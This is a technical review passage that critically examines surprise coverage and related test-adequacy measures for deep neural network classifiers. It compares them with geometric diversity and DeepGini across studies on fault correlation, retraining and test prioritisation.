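A correlation that is not statistically significant can still be nonzero. The LSC correlations in the table are positive in 11 of 12 cases and average about 0.12. If that were the true correlation, a sample of 60 suites would give a significant result only about 15% of the time, or in four or five of 30 cases. The study found three, so its figures fit a weak positive correlation better than none. A correlation of 0.12 is too weak to be of much use, because it accounts for less than 2% of the variation in how suites rank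 by fault count. The DSC correlations average almost exactly zero.

The study also compared surprise coverage with geometric diversity on the same suites, in 25 cases for each criterion. LSC had a significant positive correlation with diversity in one case (0.46). DSC had no significant positive correlations and one significant negative correlation (−0.35). Random suites of natural images with higher surprise coverage were therefore not noticeably more diverse by this measure.

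### Did the design favour geometric diversity?

The fault clusters and geometric diversity are both computed from VGG-16 features. If a suite's images are far apart in those features, its mispredicted images probably are too, which makes them likely to fall into different clusters. Surprise coverage uses the tested network's own neurons, so it lacks this advantage.

The researchers also clustered all the test images, correct and incorrect, and checked whether suites that reached more of these clusters contained more faults. In eight comparisons, the correlations ranged from −0.27 to 0.17, and the only significant one was negative. This suggests that including more kinds of image in a suite does not automatically raise its fault count. But the clusters again came from VGG-16 features, so the check doesn't establish how geometric diversity would perform if the fault clusters came from a different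 network's features.

The shared features can't be the whole explanation either. The study also measured the standard deviation of the same features, which correlated significantly and positively with fault counts in only ten of the 30 cases.

Another concern is that geometric diversity's success depends on counting clusters. Aghababaeyan and colleagues mention preliminary experiments in which neither diversity nor coverage correlated significantly with plain misprediction rates. They did not report the figures, and suggested that redundant mispredictions had obscured the result.

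That explanation is more plausible for large suites than for small ones. LeNet-5 misclassified 1,215 of the 10,000 MNIST test digits, and 58 of these belonged to no cluster, so a random suite of 100 contains about 11.6 clustered mispredictions. If all 85 clusters were equally common, these would come from about 10.9 clusters. Counting faults would then be almost the same as counting mispredictions, yet geometric diversity correlated at 0.34 with the fault count at this size. In a suite of 1,000, about 116 mispredictions would come from about 63 clusters, so grouping would matter much more. If cluster sizes were very unequal, small suites would contain more mispredictions from the same cluster, which may explain part of the difference.

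A retraining experiment provides independent support for the clusters themselves. For each of the ten largest clusters on each of the two CIFAR-10 networks, the researchers added 85% of the cluster's images to the training data, retrained the network and tested it on the remaining 15%. The networks had originally misclassified all of these images. After retraining, they correctly classified on average 67% and 69% of the held-out images, compared with 28% and 30% of the images in other clusters. The clusters therefore seem to capture something that mispredictions have in common. Retraining without added images would have been a useful control, because a second training run can correct some mistakes by chance.

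The geometric diversity results are also surprisingly consistent. With only 60 suites, chance should make the measured correlations vary by about 0.12 either side of the true value. If the true correlation were 0.3 in every case, about a third of the 30 results should have missed significance, but all 30 were significant. Another team should repeat the experiment with new random suites before anyone treats the measure's lead as settled.

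### A thousand buckets for a hundred images

The usual settings are also poorly suited to small suites. If scores were equally likely to fall into any of the 1,000 buckets, a suite of 100 images would fill 95 on average, with a standard deviation of about two. Most suites would therefore have coverage between 9.3% and 9.7%, and coverage could hardly predict anything because the differences would come from a few images that happened to share a bucket.

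Real scores are less even, so coverage varies more than this and depends partly on how many unusual images a suite contains. LSA also has no common unit, so a bound from one digit network may be far too high for another, leaving most buckets impossible to fill. The researchers adapted the feature layer for geometric diversity to the size of the suite but took the coverage settings from earlier work. A fairer comparison would set the bounds for each network and try several numbers of buckets, such as 20, 50 and 200 for suites of 100.

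Better settings might help LSC more than DSC. On MNIST with LeNet-5, the LSC correlation reached 0.32 for suites of 400 images, similar to the results for geometric diversity. But DSC did no better than chance overall for suites of 1,000 images, even though larger suites work better with 1,000 buckets.

### Recent evidence from other researchers

Later work has not settled the question. In 2025, Guo and colleagues still listed the correlation between structural coverage and the goals of testing among the field's open challenges. In 2026, Kao and colleagues presented a toolkit that should make comparisons easier because it also includes mutation scores and input distribution coverage, which measures how many combinations of learned image features a suite contains. Their paper describes the software but does not test which measure best predicts faults.

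Vekariya and colleagues tested DSC against seeded defects and found the correlation of 0.25 mentioned earlier. They used classifiers for MNIST digits, house numbers and traffic signs. Their 129 altered networks represented 15 distinct faults introduced before training. They measured how well these defects were exposed by the original test sets and by "corner cases", which a tool generated by altering images to find ones the network was likely to get wrong. The result is therefore not based on natural images alone.

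Their own measure, which reached 0.87, uses each image's distance from the centre of its true class, so unlike DSC it needs correct labels. Suppose a network classifies a 7 as a 1, and the image's trace lies among those of ordinary 1s. DSA compares the image with training images of 1s, so it gives a low score. The image's distance from the centre of the 7s is large, which reveals the mistake. The gap between 0.25 and 0.87 therefore partly reflects the benefit of having labels, and it would be fairer to compare the new measure with another that uses them.

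### Two earlier comparisons

Chen and colleagues ran a larger experiment in 2020 with nine pairs of networks and data, including speech and driving. For each pair, they drew 500 random suites of natural inputs at each of three sizes (100, 500 and 1,000) and compared coverage with the share of inputs the network got wrong. Across the whole study, which also included suites with adversarial examples, LSC had at least a moderate positive correlation with test effectiveness for more than half of the pairs. According to Aghababaeyan and colleagues, however, the study found no strong correlation between coverage and misprediction rates when the suites contained only natural inputs.

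With 500 suites, even a correlation of 0.09 is significant, so that result can't be due to having too few suites. The bounds might explain it. Chen and colleagues set them to the lowest and highest scores of all the test inputs. If those inputs included adversarial examples with very high scores, natural images would have fallen into a few buckets at the bottom of the range.

In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl of the University of Minnesota used coverage to build test suites instead of scoring random ones. They went through a large pool of images in random order and kept an image only if it filled a new bucket, up to a limit of 10,000 images. They used either 20,000 or 30,000 DSA buckets, two or three times the image limit.

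The paper defines its measure as the share of a suite's images that the network gets wrong, but the published figures fit a different one, the share of all the errors in the pool that the suite found. The CIFAR-10 pool had 88,000 images, so a random 10,000 should contain 11.4% of its errors. Random suites scored almost exactly that, even for a network that got 31% of its test images wrong. Comparisons with random selection remain valid either way:

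| Network and images | Random | DSA, 20,000 buckets | DSA, 30,000 buckets |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 11.0% | 20.7% | 15.1% |
| Network-in-Network, MNIST | 11.5% | 24.4% | 19.1% |
| ResNet-32, MNIST | 11.0% | 26.6% | 25.9% |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 11.4% | 10.9% | 11.4% |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | 11.2% | 17.8% | 13.8% |

For digits, suites built with 20,000 buckets found about twice as many errors as random ones. For CIFAR-10, the advantage was smaller with ResNet-32 and absent with LeNet.

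This is the best evidence for surprise coverage on inputs that nobody altered to mislead the network. However, the pools included artificially corrupted images, such as blurred or noisy ones, which tend to have higher surprise scores and to cause more errors. A method that selects surprising images would therefore find more errors in such a pool than among ordinary photographs.

The selection procedure explains why selecting by coverage can succeed where random suites show almost no correlation. Ordinary images soon fill the buckets for common scores, and the procedure then rejects most of them. It continues to accept images with rare scores, so the suite ends up with a larger share of unusual images than the pool. With more buckets, fewer images share one, and the procedure rejects fewer. If every image had its own bucket, the procedure would accept them all in order and the suite would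 be random. Consistent with this, 30,000 buckets gave figures closer to random selection in every row where coverage helped.

Byun and colleagues found still more errors by choosing the images the network was least certain about, without using coverage. Combining that method with DSA coverage reduced the number of errors found.

### Why a good score for inputs can be a poor score for suites

Surprise scores can help find errors even if surprise coverage does not. *MetaSel* (2025) links a high LSA to a greater chance of misprediction, but surprise coverage loses much of this information when it combines a suite's scores.

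Suppose there are ten buckets, and the network's error rate is 5% in the first, 10% in the second and so on up to 50% in the tenth. The surprise score would then be an excellent guide to errors on single inputs. Here are four suites of 100 inputs:

| Inputs in each bucket | Surprise coverage | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|
| 91 in bucket 1, one in each other bucket | 100% | 7.3 |
| Ten in each bucket | 100% | 27.5 |
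| 91 in bucket 10, one in each other bucket | 100% | 47.8 |
| All 100 in bucket 10 | 10% | 50 |

Three suites have full coverage but very different numbers of errors, and the suite with the lowest coverage has the most errors. Ninety-one error-prone inputs in bucket 10 add no more to coverage than one would.

Counting distinct faults doesn't solve the problem. A digit network might confuse fours with nines, threes with eights, and sevens with ones, and one misread image from each pair might have a DSA of 0.9. The three images reveal three different faults but fill one bucket. Three misread sevens with scores of 0.5, 0.9 and 1.3 might reveal only one fault but fill three buckets.

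Random suites make the relationship weaker still, as the uneven source from the earlier examples shows. It sends 91% of its inputs to one common bucket and 1% to each of nine rare ones. Suppose that the network gets 5% of the inputs in the common bucket wrong and 50% of those in the rare buckets. The table gives the correlation between the number of errors in a random suite and two possible predictors:

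| Suite size | Correlation with surprise coverage | Correlation with number of inputs in rare buckets |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.45 |

In a suite of ten inputs, rare inputs seldom share a bucket, so coverage is almost a count of them. In a suite of 1,000, nearly every bucket contains at least one input, so coverage is nearly always 100%, whether the suite has 70 rare inputs or 110. The number of rare inputs is equally informative at every suite size.

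Even the number of rare inputs has a correlation of only 0.45 with the number of errors, although a rare input is ten times as likely to produce an error as a common one. Random suites from one source contain similar mixtures of inputs, so much of the difference in their error counts is luck. The correlations of about 0.3 for geometric diversity may therefore be respectable for a measure that uses no labels. In this example, the number of inputs with rare scores is a better predictor of which of two suites of 1,000 inputs will produce more errors than the number of buckets those inputs fill.

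## Using surprise scores to choose training data and order tests

Guo and colleagues distinguish between using coverage to measure how adequate a test suite is and using it to choose which inputs to generate, label or run first. Researchers have tested surprise for the second use in two kinds of experiment. In 2019, Kim, Feldt and Yoo retrained networks on images drawn from narrow or wide ranges of surprise scores. Other researchers later ordered unlabelled inputs by surprise score, hoping to place the ones the network got wrong near the front.

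### Retraining on 100 altered images

Kim and colleagues retrained the MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers and the Dave-2 steering network on images chosen by surprise. They defined four overlapping ranges of surprise: the lowest quarter of the scale from 0 to the upper bound *U*, the lower half, the lowest three quarters and the full range. For each range, they picked 100 adversarial or synthetic images at random and trained the network on them for five more epochs, or passes through the data. Then they measured its performance on all the images altered by the same method. They repeated each retraining 20 times. They expected the wider ranges to work better because they considered the images in them more diverse.

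Two surprise scores, two classifiers and five attacks make 20 configurations, and Dave-2 adds three. The full range gave the best average result in 13 of the 23, the lower half in five, and the other two ranges in three each, with one tie counted twice. If all four ranges were equally good and the configurations were independent, the full range would be best in 13 or more about once in 800 tries. The configurations share networks and attacks, so chance would produce this result more often than that, but the full range probably had some real advantage.

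The abstract says that this kind of sampling can improve accuracy against adversarial examples "by up to 77.5%". The figure comes from MNIST digits altered by the FGSM attack, with DSA as the surprise score. Average accuracy on those digits was 15.60% after retraining on the lowest quarter and 27.69% after retraining on the full range, and

(27.69 − 15.60)/15.60 = 0.775.

The gain is relative and amounts to 12.1 percentage points. (The paper's text gives 28.69% instead of the table's 27.69%, but that would make the gain 83.9%.) The better of the two retrained networks still got 72% of the altered digits wrong.

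A larger rise, from 9.40% to 40.94% for BIM-B digits, looked to Kim and colleagues like an outlier, so they did not use it as the headline. Here are five of the 20 classifier configurations, with average accuracy in percent and the standard deviation over 20 runs in brackets:

| Network, score and attack | Before | Lowest quarter | Lower half | Lowest three quarters | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
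| MNIST, DSA, FGSM | 11.7 | 15.6 (2.1) | 19.7 (4.3) | 26.4 (6.2) | 27.7 (5.6) |
| MNIST, LSA, FGSM | 11.7 | 25.8 (2.0) | 28.5 (2.9) | 29.7 (3.6) | 23.7 (5.0) |
| MNIST, LSA, BIM-A | 9.4 | 95.1 (0.7) | 95.7 (0.4) | 95.9 (1.0) | 95.9 (0.8) |
| CIFAR-10, LSA, Carlini–Wagner | 0.3 | 34.4 (2.8) | 43.0 (2.8) | 45.6 (2.2) | 45.7 (2.0) |
| CIFAR-10, DSA, FGSM | 6.1 | 14.9 (2.2) | 14.6 (2.0) | 13.8 (1.9) | 13.1 (1.4) |

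With 20 runs per range, the standard error of a difference between two averages is √((*σ*₁² + *σ*₂²)/20), where *σ*₁ and *σ*₂ are the two standard deviations. For the main case it is about 1.3 points, so the difference of 12.1 points is real. But the full range scored only 1.3 points higher than the lowest three quarters, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When LSA replaced DSA for the same attack, the full range came last.

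In eight of its 13 wins, the full range led the runner-up by less than a quarter of a percentage point. Only four of the 13 leads were more than twice their standard error, and the largest of those was 1.9 points. Retraining itself usually affected accuracy far more than the choice of range did. On BIM-A digits, for example, retraining on 100 images from any of the four LSA ranges raised accuracy from 9% to at least 95%, and the ranges differed by less than one point.

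### What the experiment varied

The four ranges differ in width, but a wider range doesn't necessarily give much more surprise coverage. With 1,000 buckets, the lowest quarter contains 250. If scores were spread evenly, 100 random images from that quarter would fill about 83 buckets on average, and 100 from the full range would fill about 95. Making the range four times as wide would raise coverage only from 8.3% to 9.5%. Real scores are less even, and Kim and colleagues did not report the coverage of their samples, so we can't tell whether the samples with higher coverage made better training data.

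Widening the range also raises the average surprise of the sample, so the benefit might come from including very surprising images rather than from mixing them with familiar ones. A fifth sample, drawn only from the highest quarter, would have helped separate these explanations.

A more basic problem with the claim that surprise guided the retraining is that choosing 100 images at random from the full range just means choosing them from all the altered images that score no higher than *U*. If few images score above *U*, a developer could get nearly the same sample without calculating any surprise scores. The experiment therefore mainly shows that training only on the least surprising images is often worse than training on a random selection.

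### The 2023 repeat

Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment in their journal article with MDSA, two more classifiers and the revised bounds. They report that the full range was best in 39 of 66 configurations. Their tables contain results for only 63, because there are none for the JSMA attack on CIFAR-100, and the full range was best in 36 of these 63. Both shares are close to the 13 of 23 in the first experiment.

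The headline gain shrank. For FGSM digits and DSA, average accuracy was 24.57% with the lowest quarter and 28.86% with the full range, a difference of 4.3 points or a relative gain of 17.5%. This difference is still more than four times its standard error. (The new tables give variances, so a reader has to take square roots before comparing the spread with the 2019 figures.)

Some results changed much more between 2019 and 2023. In 2019, retraining on Carlini–Wagner digits chosen by LSA raised accuracy from 8.9% to about 92.5%, whichever range the digits came from. In 2023, it raised accuracy from 9.7% to at most 15.2%. The new lower bound for LSA may have contributed, because it shifted the lowest quarter of the range from 0 to 500 down to −180 to 365, but the article includes no discussion of the change. For Dave-2, choosing inputs from the full range gave the best result in none of the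 three configurations in 2019 and in all six in 2023.

On CIFAR-100, retraining did not raise average accuracy for three of the four attacks, whichever range was used. For example, accuracy fell from 44.4% to between 39.4% and 41.3% for BIM-A.

Kim and colleagues withdrew much of their earlier conclusion. They found that the effects were usually small and followed no consistent pattern across ranges, attacks and scores, and they advised against using surprise alone to guide retraining. They now argue that an input with a high score is unlike the training data and therefore a candidate for further training, but that other inputs may be more useful. They also suggest that the benefit may depend on how thoroughly the network was trained beforehand.

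Weiss and Tonella had meanwhile run a retraining experiment with the missing control, a random selection of the same size. They split each test set in two, chose retraining inputs from one part and measured accuracy on the other, whereas Kim and colleagues had measured accuracy on a collection that included the 100 retraining images. To select by surprise, they took the inputs with the highest scores rather than sampling from ranges of scores. They trained 100 networks from different random starts for each of four tasks.

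On a mixture of ordinary and corrupted Fashion-MNIST images, average accuracy was 72.2% before retraining and 75.2% after retraining on randomly chosen inputs. Choosing inputs by DSA instead of at random added 1.4 points. On the other three mixed sets, DSA added between 0.4 and 0.8 points, and on purely ordinary data it never added more than 0.24. High surprise can therefore help to choose training data, at least when some of the new data is corrupted, but most of the improvement on Fashion-MNIST came from having more data. DSA did about as well as scores based on the network's confidence in its answers, with no statistically significant difference between them.

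### Greedy ordering and its limit

Ordering tests has a simpler aim than retraining. A team that has 10,000 unlabelled images but can only afford to label 500 wants those 500 to include as many of the network's mistakes as possible.

*DeepGini* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2019) describes a greedy method for ordering tests that testers of ordinary software have long used. The method starts with the test that reaches the most targets, then repeatedly picks the test that reaches the most targets not yet reached. Once no remaining test adds coverage, it ranks the rest by the coverage each achieves alone and breaks ties at random.

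Surprise coverage gives this method very little information for ordering tests, because each input fills at most one bucket. Suppose *m* inputs within the range occupy *s* buckets. At every step, all the inputs that would fill a new bucket are tied, and after *s* picks none of the remaining *m* − *s* inputs can raise coverage.

Greedy selection therefore requires only that the first *s* inputs come from *s* different buckets. If bucket *i* contains *mᵢ* inputs, the number of orderings that meet this condition is

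*s*! × (*m*₁ × *m*₂ × … × *mₛ*) × (*m* − *s*)!,

where the middle term counts the ways to pick one input from each occupied bucket. In the first worked example, six inputs fell within the range and occupied five buckets, one of which held two inputs. The formula gives 120 × 2 × 1 = 240, so a third of the 720 possible orderings are equally good by this method.

With 10,000 inputs and 1,000 buckets, at least 9,000 inputs come after coverage has stopped rising, and a tie rule decides their order. Feng and colleagues' rule can't separate inputs within the range, because each achieves the same coverage on its own, so at least nine tenths of the ordering is random. This can also happen with neuron criteria. Feng and colleagues report that about 1% of a test set is enough to maximize one such criterion, top-*k* neuron coverage.

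Sorting by the raw surprise score ranks every input from most to least surprising, with ties only between equal scores. If errors become more common as surprise rises, this ordering puts more of them near the front. Greedy coverage gives a bucket of very familiar inputs the same priority as a bucket of very surprising ones.

### How to score an ordering

The usual measure is the average percentage of faults detected, or APFD. If a set of *N* inputs contains *M* errors at positions *p*₁ to *p_M*, then

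APFD = 1 − (*p*₁ + … + *p_M*)/(*N* × *M*) + 1/(2*N*).

With ten inputs and two errors, APFD is 85% if the errors are in positions 1 and 3, and 15% if they are in positions 8 and 10. A random ordering averages 50%. A perfect ordering, which puts all *M* errors first among the *N* inputs, scores 1 − *M*/(2*N*). That is 99.5% if the network gets 1% of the inputs wrong, but only 90% if it gets 20% wrong.

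This formula makes it possible to calculate how well greedy coverage can do when ties are random. Let *a* be the share of inputs that come before coverage stops rising, and *q* the share of errors among those inputs, counted as a fraction of all the errors in the set. Errors in the early part have an average position of about *aN*/2, and the others of about (1 + *a*)*N*/2. Substituting these gives

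APFD ≈ 1/2 + (*q* − *a*)/2.

APFD is 50% if the first tenth of the inputs contains a tenth of the errors, and 60% if it contains three tenths.

The number of buckets also limits how high APFD can be. Suppose there are 1,000 buckets and 10,000 images, of which the network gets 1,970 wrong. Even if all of the first 1,000 images were errors, *q* would be 1,000/1,970, or about 0.51, and APFD would be about 70%. A perfect ordering would score 90%.

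### The 2022 replication

Feng and colleagues proposed an alternative, DeepGini, that ignores the inside of the network. A classifier gives each class a probability, and DeepGini is

1 − Σ *p_c*²,

where *p_c* is the probability of class *c*. If the network gives two classes 0.9 and 0.1, the score is 1 − 0.82 = 0.18. If it gives both 0.5, the score is 0.5, the maximum for two classes. Inputs with high scores, about which the network is least decided, go first.

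Weiss and Tonella checked Feng and colleagues' finding that DeepGini orders tests better than neuron coverage and surprise coverage. They wrote their own code and compared 39 orderings on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and IMDB film reviews, again with 100 networks per task. For each task they used the ordinary test set and a larger one with corrupted inputs, such as noisy images or misspelt text.

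They avoided adversarial examples because an attack that changes an input just enough to alter the network's answer tends to leave the network undecided, which would favour DeepGini. DeepGini had scored above 98% on adversarial digits in the original study, and it scored 87.8% on the set with corrupted digits.

The table gives average APFD in percent, first for the ordinary test set and then for the one with corrupted inputs. The three surprise rows use raw scores.

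| Ordering | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGini | 98.2, 87.8 | 86.4, 72.4 | 70.9, 68.9 | 73.5, 68.9 |
| Lowest top probability | 98.2, 88.1 | 86.4, 72.3 | 70.8, 68.8 | 73.5, 68.9 |
| DSA | 92.5, 69.7 | 76.7, 71.5 | 61.2, 57.9 | 66.2, 65.2 |
| MDSA | 89.9, 68.6 | 64.3, 64.3 | 56.1, 53.0 | 65.8, 64.1 |
| LSA | 87.5, 65.1 | 61.0, 64.3 | 49.8, 47.3 | 55.8, 56.1 |
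| Greedy neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 43.8, 48.7 | 42.5, 45.8 | 48.9, 46.7 | 26.6, 30.8 |

The replication confirmed that DeepGini beats surprise coverage and neuron coverage on all eight test sets. It also found that a simpler method, putting the inputs with the lowest top probability first, worked equally well. DeepGini took under two seconds to order an MNIST test set, compared with over 17 minutes for DSA.

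Raw surprise scores were much better than random in most cases, so they contain information about errors. But they were not always reliable, as the LSA results on CIFAR-10 show.

Weiss and Tonella also ordered inputs by greedy surprise coverage and concluded that raw scores often do better, but they don't make clear by how much. They left the coverage results out of their table for lack of space and described them as only mildly inferior. However, they also reported an APFD of roughly 65% for greedy DSA and LSA coverage on ordinary MNIST digits, compared with 92.5% for raw DSA scores and 87.5% for raw LSA scores.

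The difference may depend on the tie rule, which the paper does not state. *Utilities*, a page in the manual for their dnn-tip software, describes a greedy function that takes the buckets each test covers and a score for each test. For surprise coverage, that score is the raw surprise. This suggests that the software uses raw surprise to order tests that add no coverage.

If greedy ordering moves *s* inputs to the front and leaves the rest in order of surprise, it can't be much worse than raw ordering on a large test set, because no error falls back by more than *s* places. With at most 1,000 occupied buckets and 10,000 digits, APFD can drop by at most ten percentage points. That is consistent with "mildly inferior" but not with a drop from 92.5% to 65%. Most of a good result under this rule would also be due to the raw scores rather than to coverage.

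### Results from 2026

A study from September 2026 gives greedy surprise coverage a broader test. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, compared a new ordering method with 23 existing techniques, 22 of which they could use to order a complete test set. Six were versions of surprise coverage, all ordered greedily. They used four image collections and two text collections, each in an ordinary, a corrupted and an adversarial version. These are some of the APFD results for the ordinary versions, with surprise calculated separately for each class:

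| Data | DSA coverage | MDSA coverage | LSA coverage | DeepGini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 49.3 | 51.4 | 55.5 | 83.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50.3 | 51.5 | 53.0 | 77.2 |
| SVHN | 50.3 | 50.7 | 49.6 | 88.7 |
| ImageNet-100 (photographs in 100 classes) | 50.2 | 55.6 | 49.9 | 86.9 |
| AG News (news articles) | 50.5 | 61.4 | 49.8 | 85.1 |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia entries) | none | 53.0 | 50.6 | 90.7 |

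Over all three versions of the data, the six surprise orderings produced 102 results, and 89 of them were between 49% and 55%. DSA coverage stayed within 0.7 points of 50%. Breaking ties at random would explain this, but Li and colleagues don't say how they broke ties. They also calculated DSA from all the intermediate layers rather than a single one, which may have made the scores less informative. They did not test orderings by raw surprise, so their results can't show how much information was lost by sorting scores into buckets.

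DeepGini also did badly on the adversarial versions of Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, scoring between 49.6% and 51.6%. Some surprise orderings scored one or two points higher. The attacks may have made these networks confident in their wrong answers, in which case DeepGini does not always have an advantage on adversarial examples. About half of the inputs were adversarial, so even a perfect ordering would probably have scored only about 75%.

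The study's own method had the highest APFD in 14 of the 18 cases. Li and colleagues combine the logarithms of two quantities. The first measures how strongly a rival class competes with the predicted class. The second is 1/*f*, where *f* is the estimated density of the predicted class's training data around the input. Since log(1/*f*) = −log *f*, the second term is a likelihood-based surprise score, like LSA but with a different density estimate. In most cases the surprise term has a weight of 0.2 and the competition term 0.8, and using both usually gave the best results. Surprise can thus improve an ordering when the method keeps each input's score and adds information about competing classes.

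### From orderings to suites

Poor orderings count against surprise coverage because they show that a suite with high coverage can be little better than a random one at finding mistakes. The inputs that greedy selection picks before coverage stops rising form a smallest possible suite with the same coverage as the whole collection. When ties are broken at random, an APFD close to 50% means that this suite contains about the same share of the errors as a random suite of the same size.

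However, APFD may rise only slightly even when a small first suite finds many more errors. In Byun and colleagues' best result for digits, greedy selection found 26.6% of the errors, against 11.0% for random selection. If the remaining digits followed in random order, APFD would be only about 58%, compared with about 50% for a fully random order. A team that can label only the first suite would care more about finding over twice as many errors in it than about the small rise in APFD.

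APFD also treats every misprediction as a separate fault. Suppose 10,000 inputs include 100 errors, ten from each of ten distinct weaknesses. One method puts exactly one error from each weakness in the first 1,000 inputs and otherwise orders the inputs at random. Its APFD is about 50%, the same as for a random ordering, but its first 1,000 inputs reveal all ten weaknesses, while a random 1,000 would reveal 6.5 on average. These studies do not show that surprise coverage reveals more weaknesses early. To find out, researchers would have to count clusters of mispredictions early in each ordering.

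A score that orders tests well is not necessarily suitable for judging test suites. For example, the 100 images with the highest DeepGini scores might all be digits halfway between a four and a nine. They would suit a team that wants to find mistakes quickly, but they would not test how the network handles the other eight digits.
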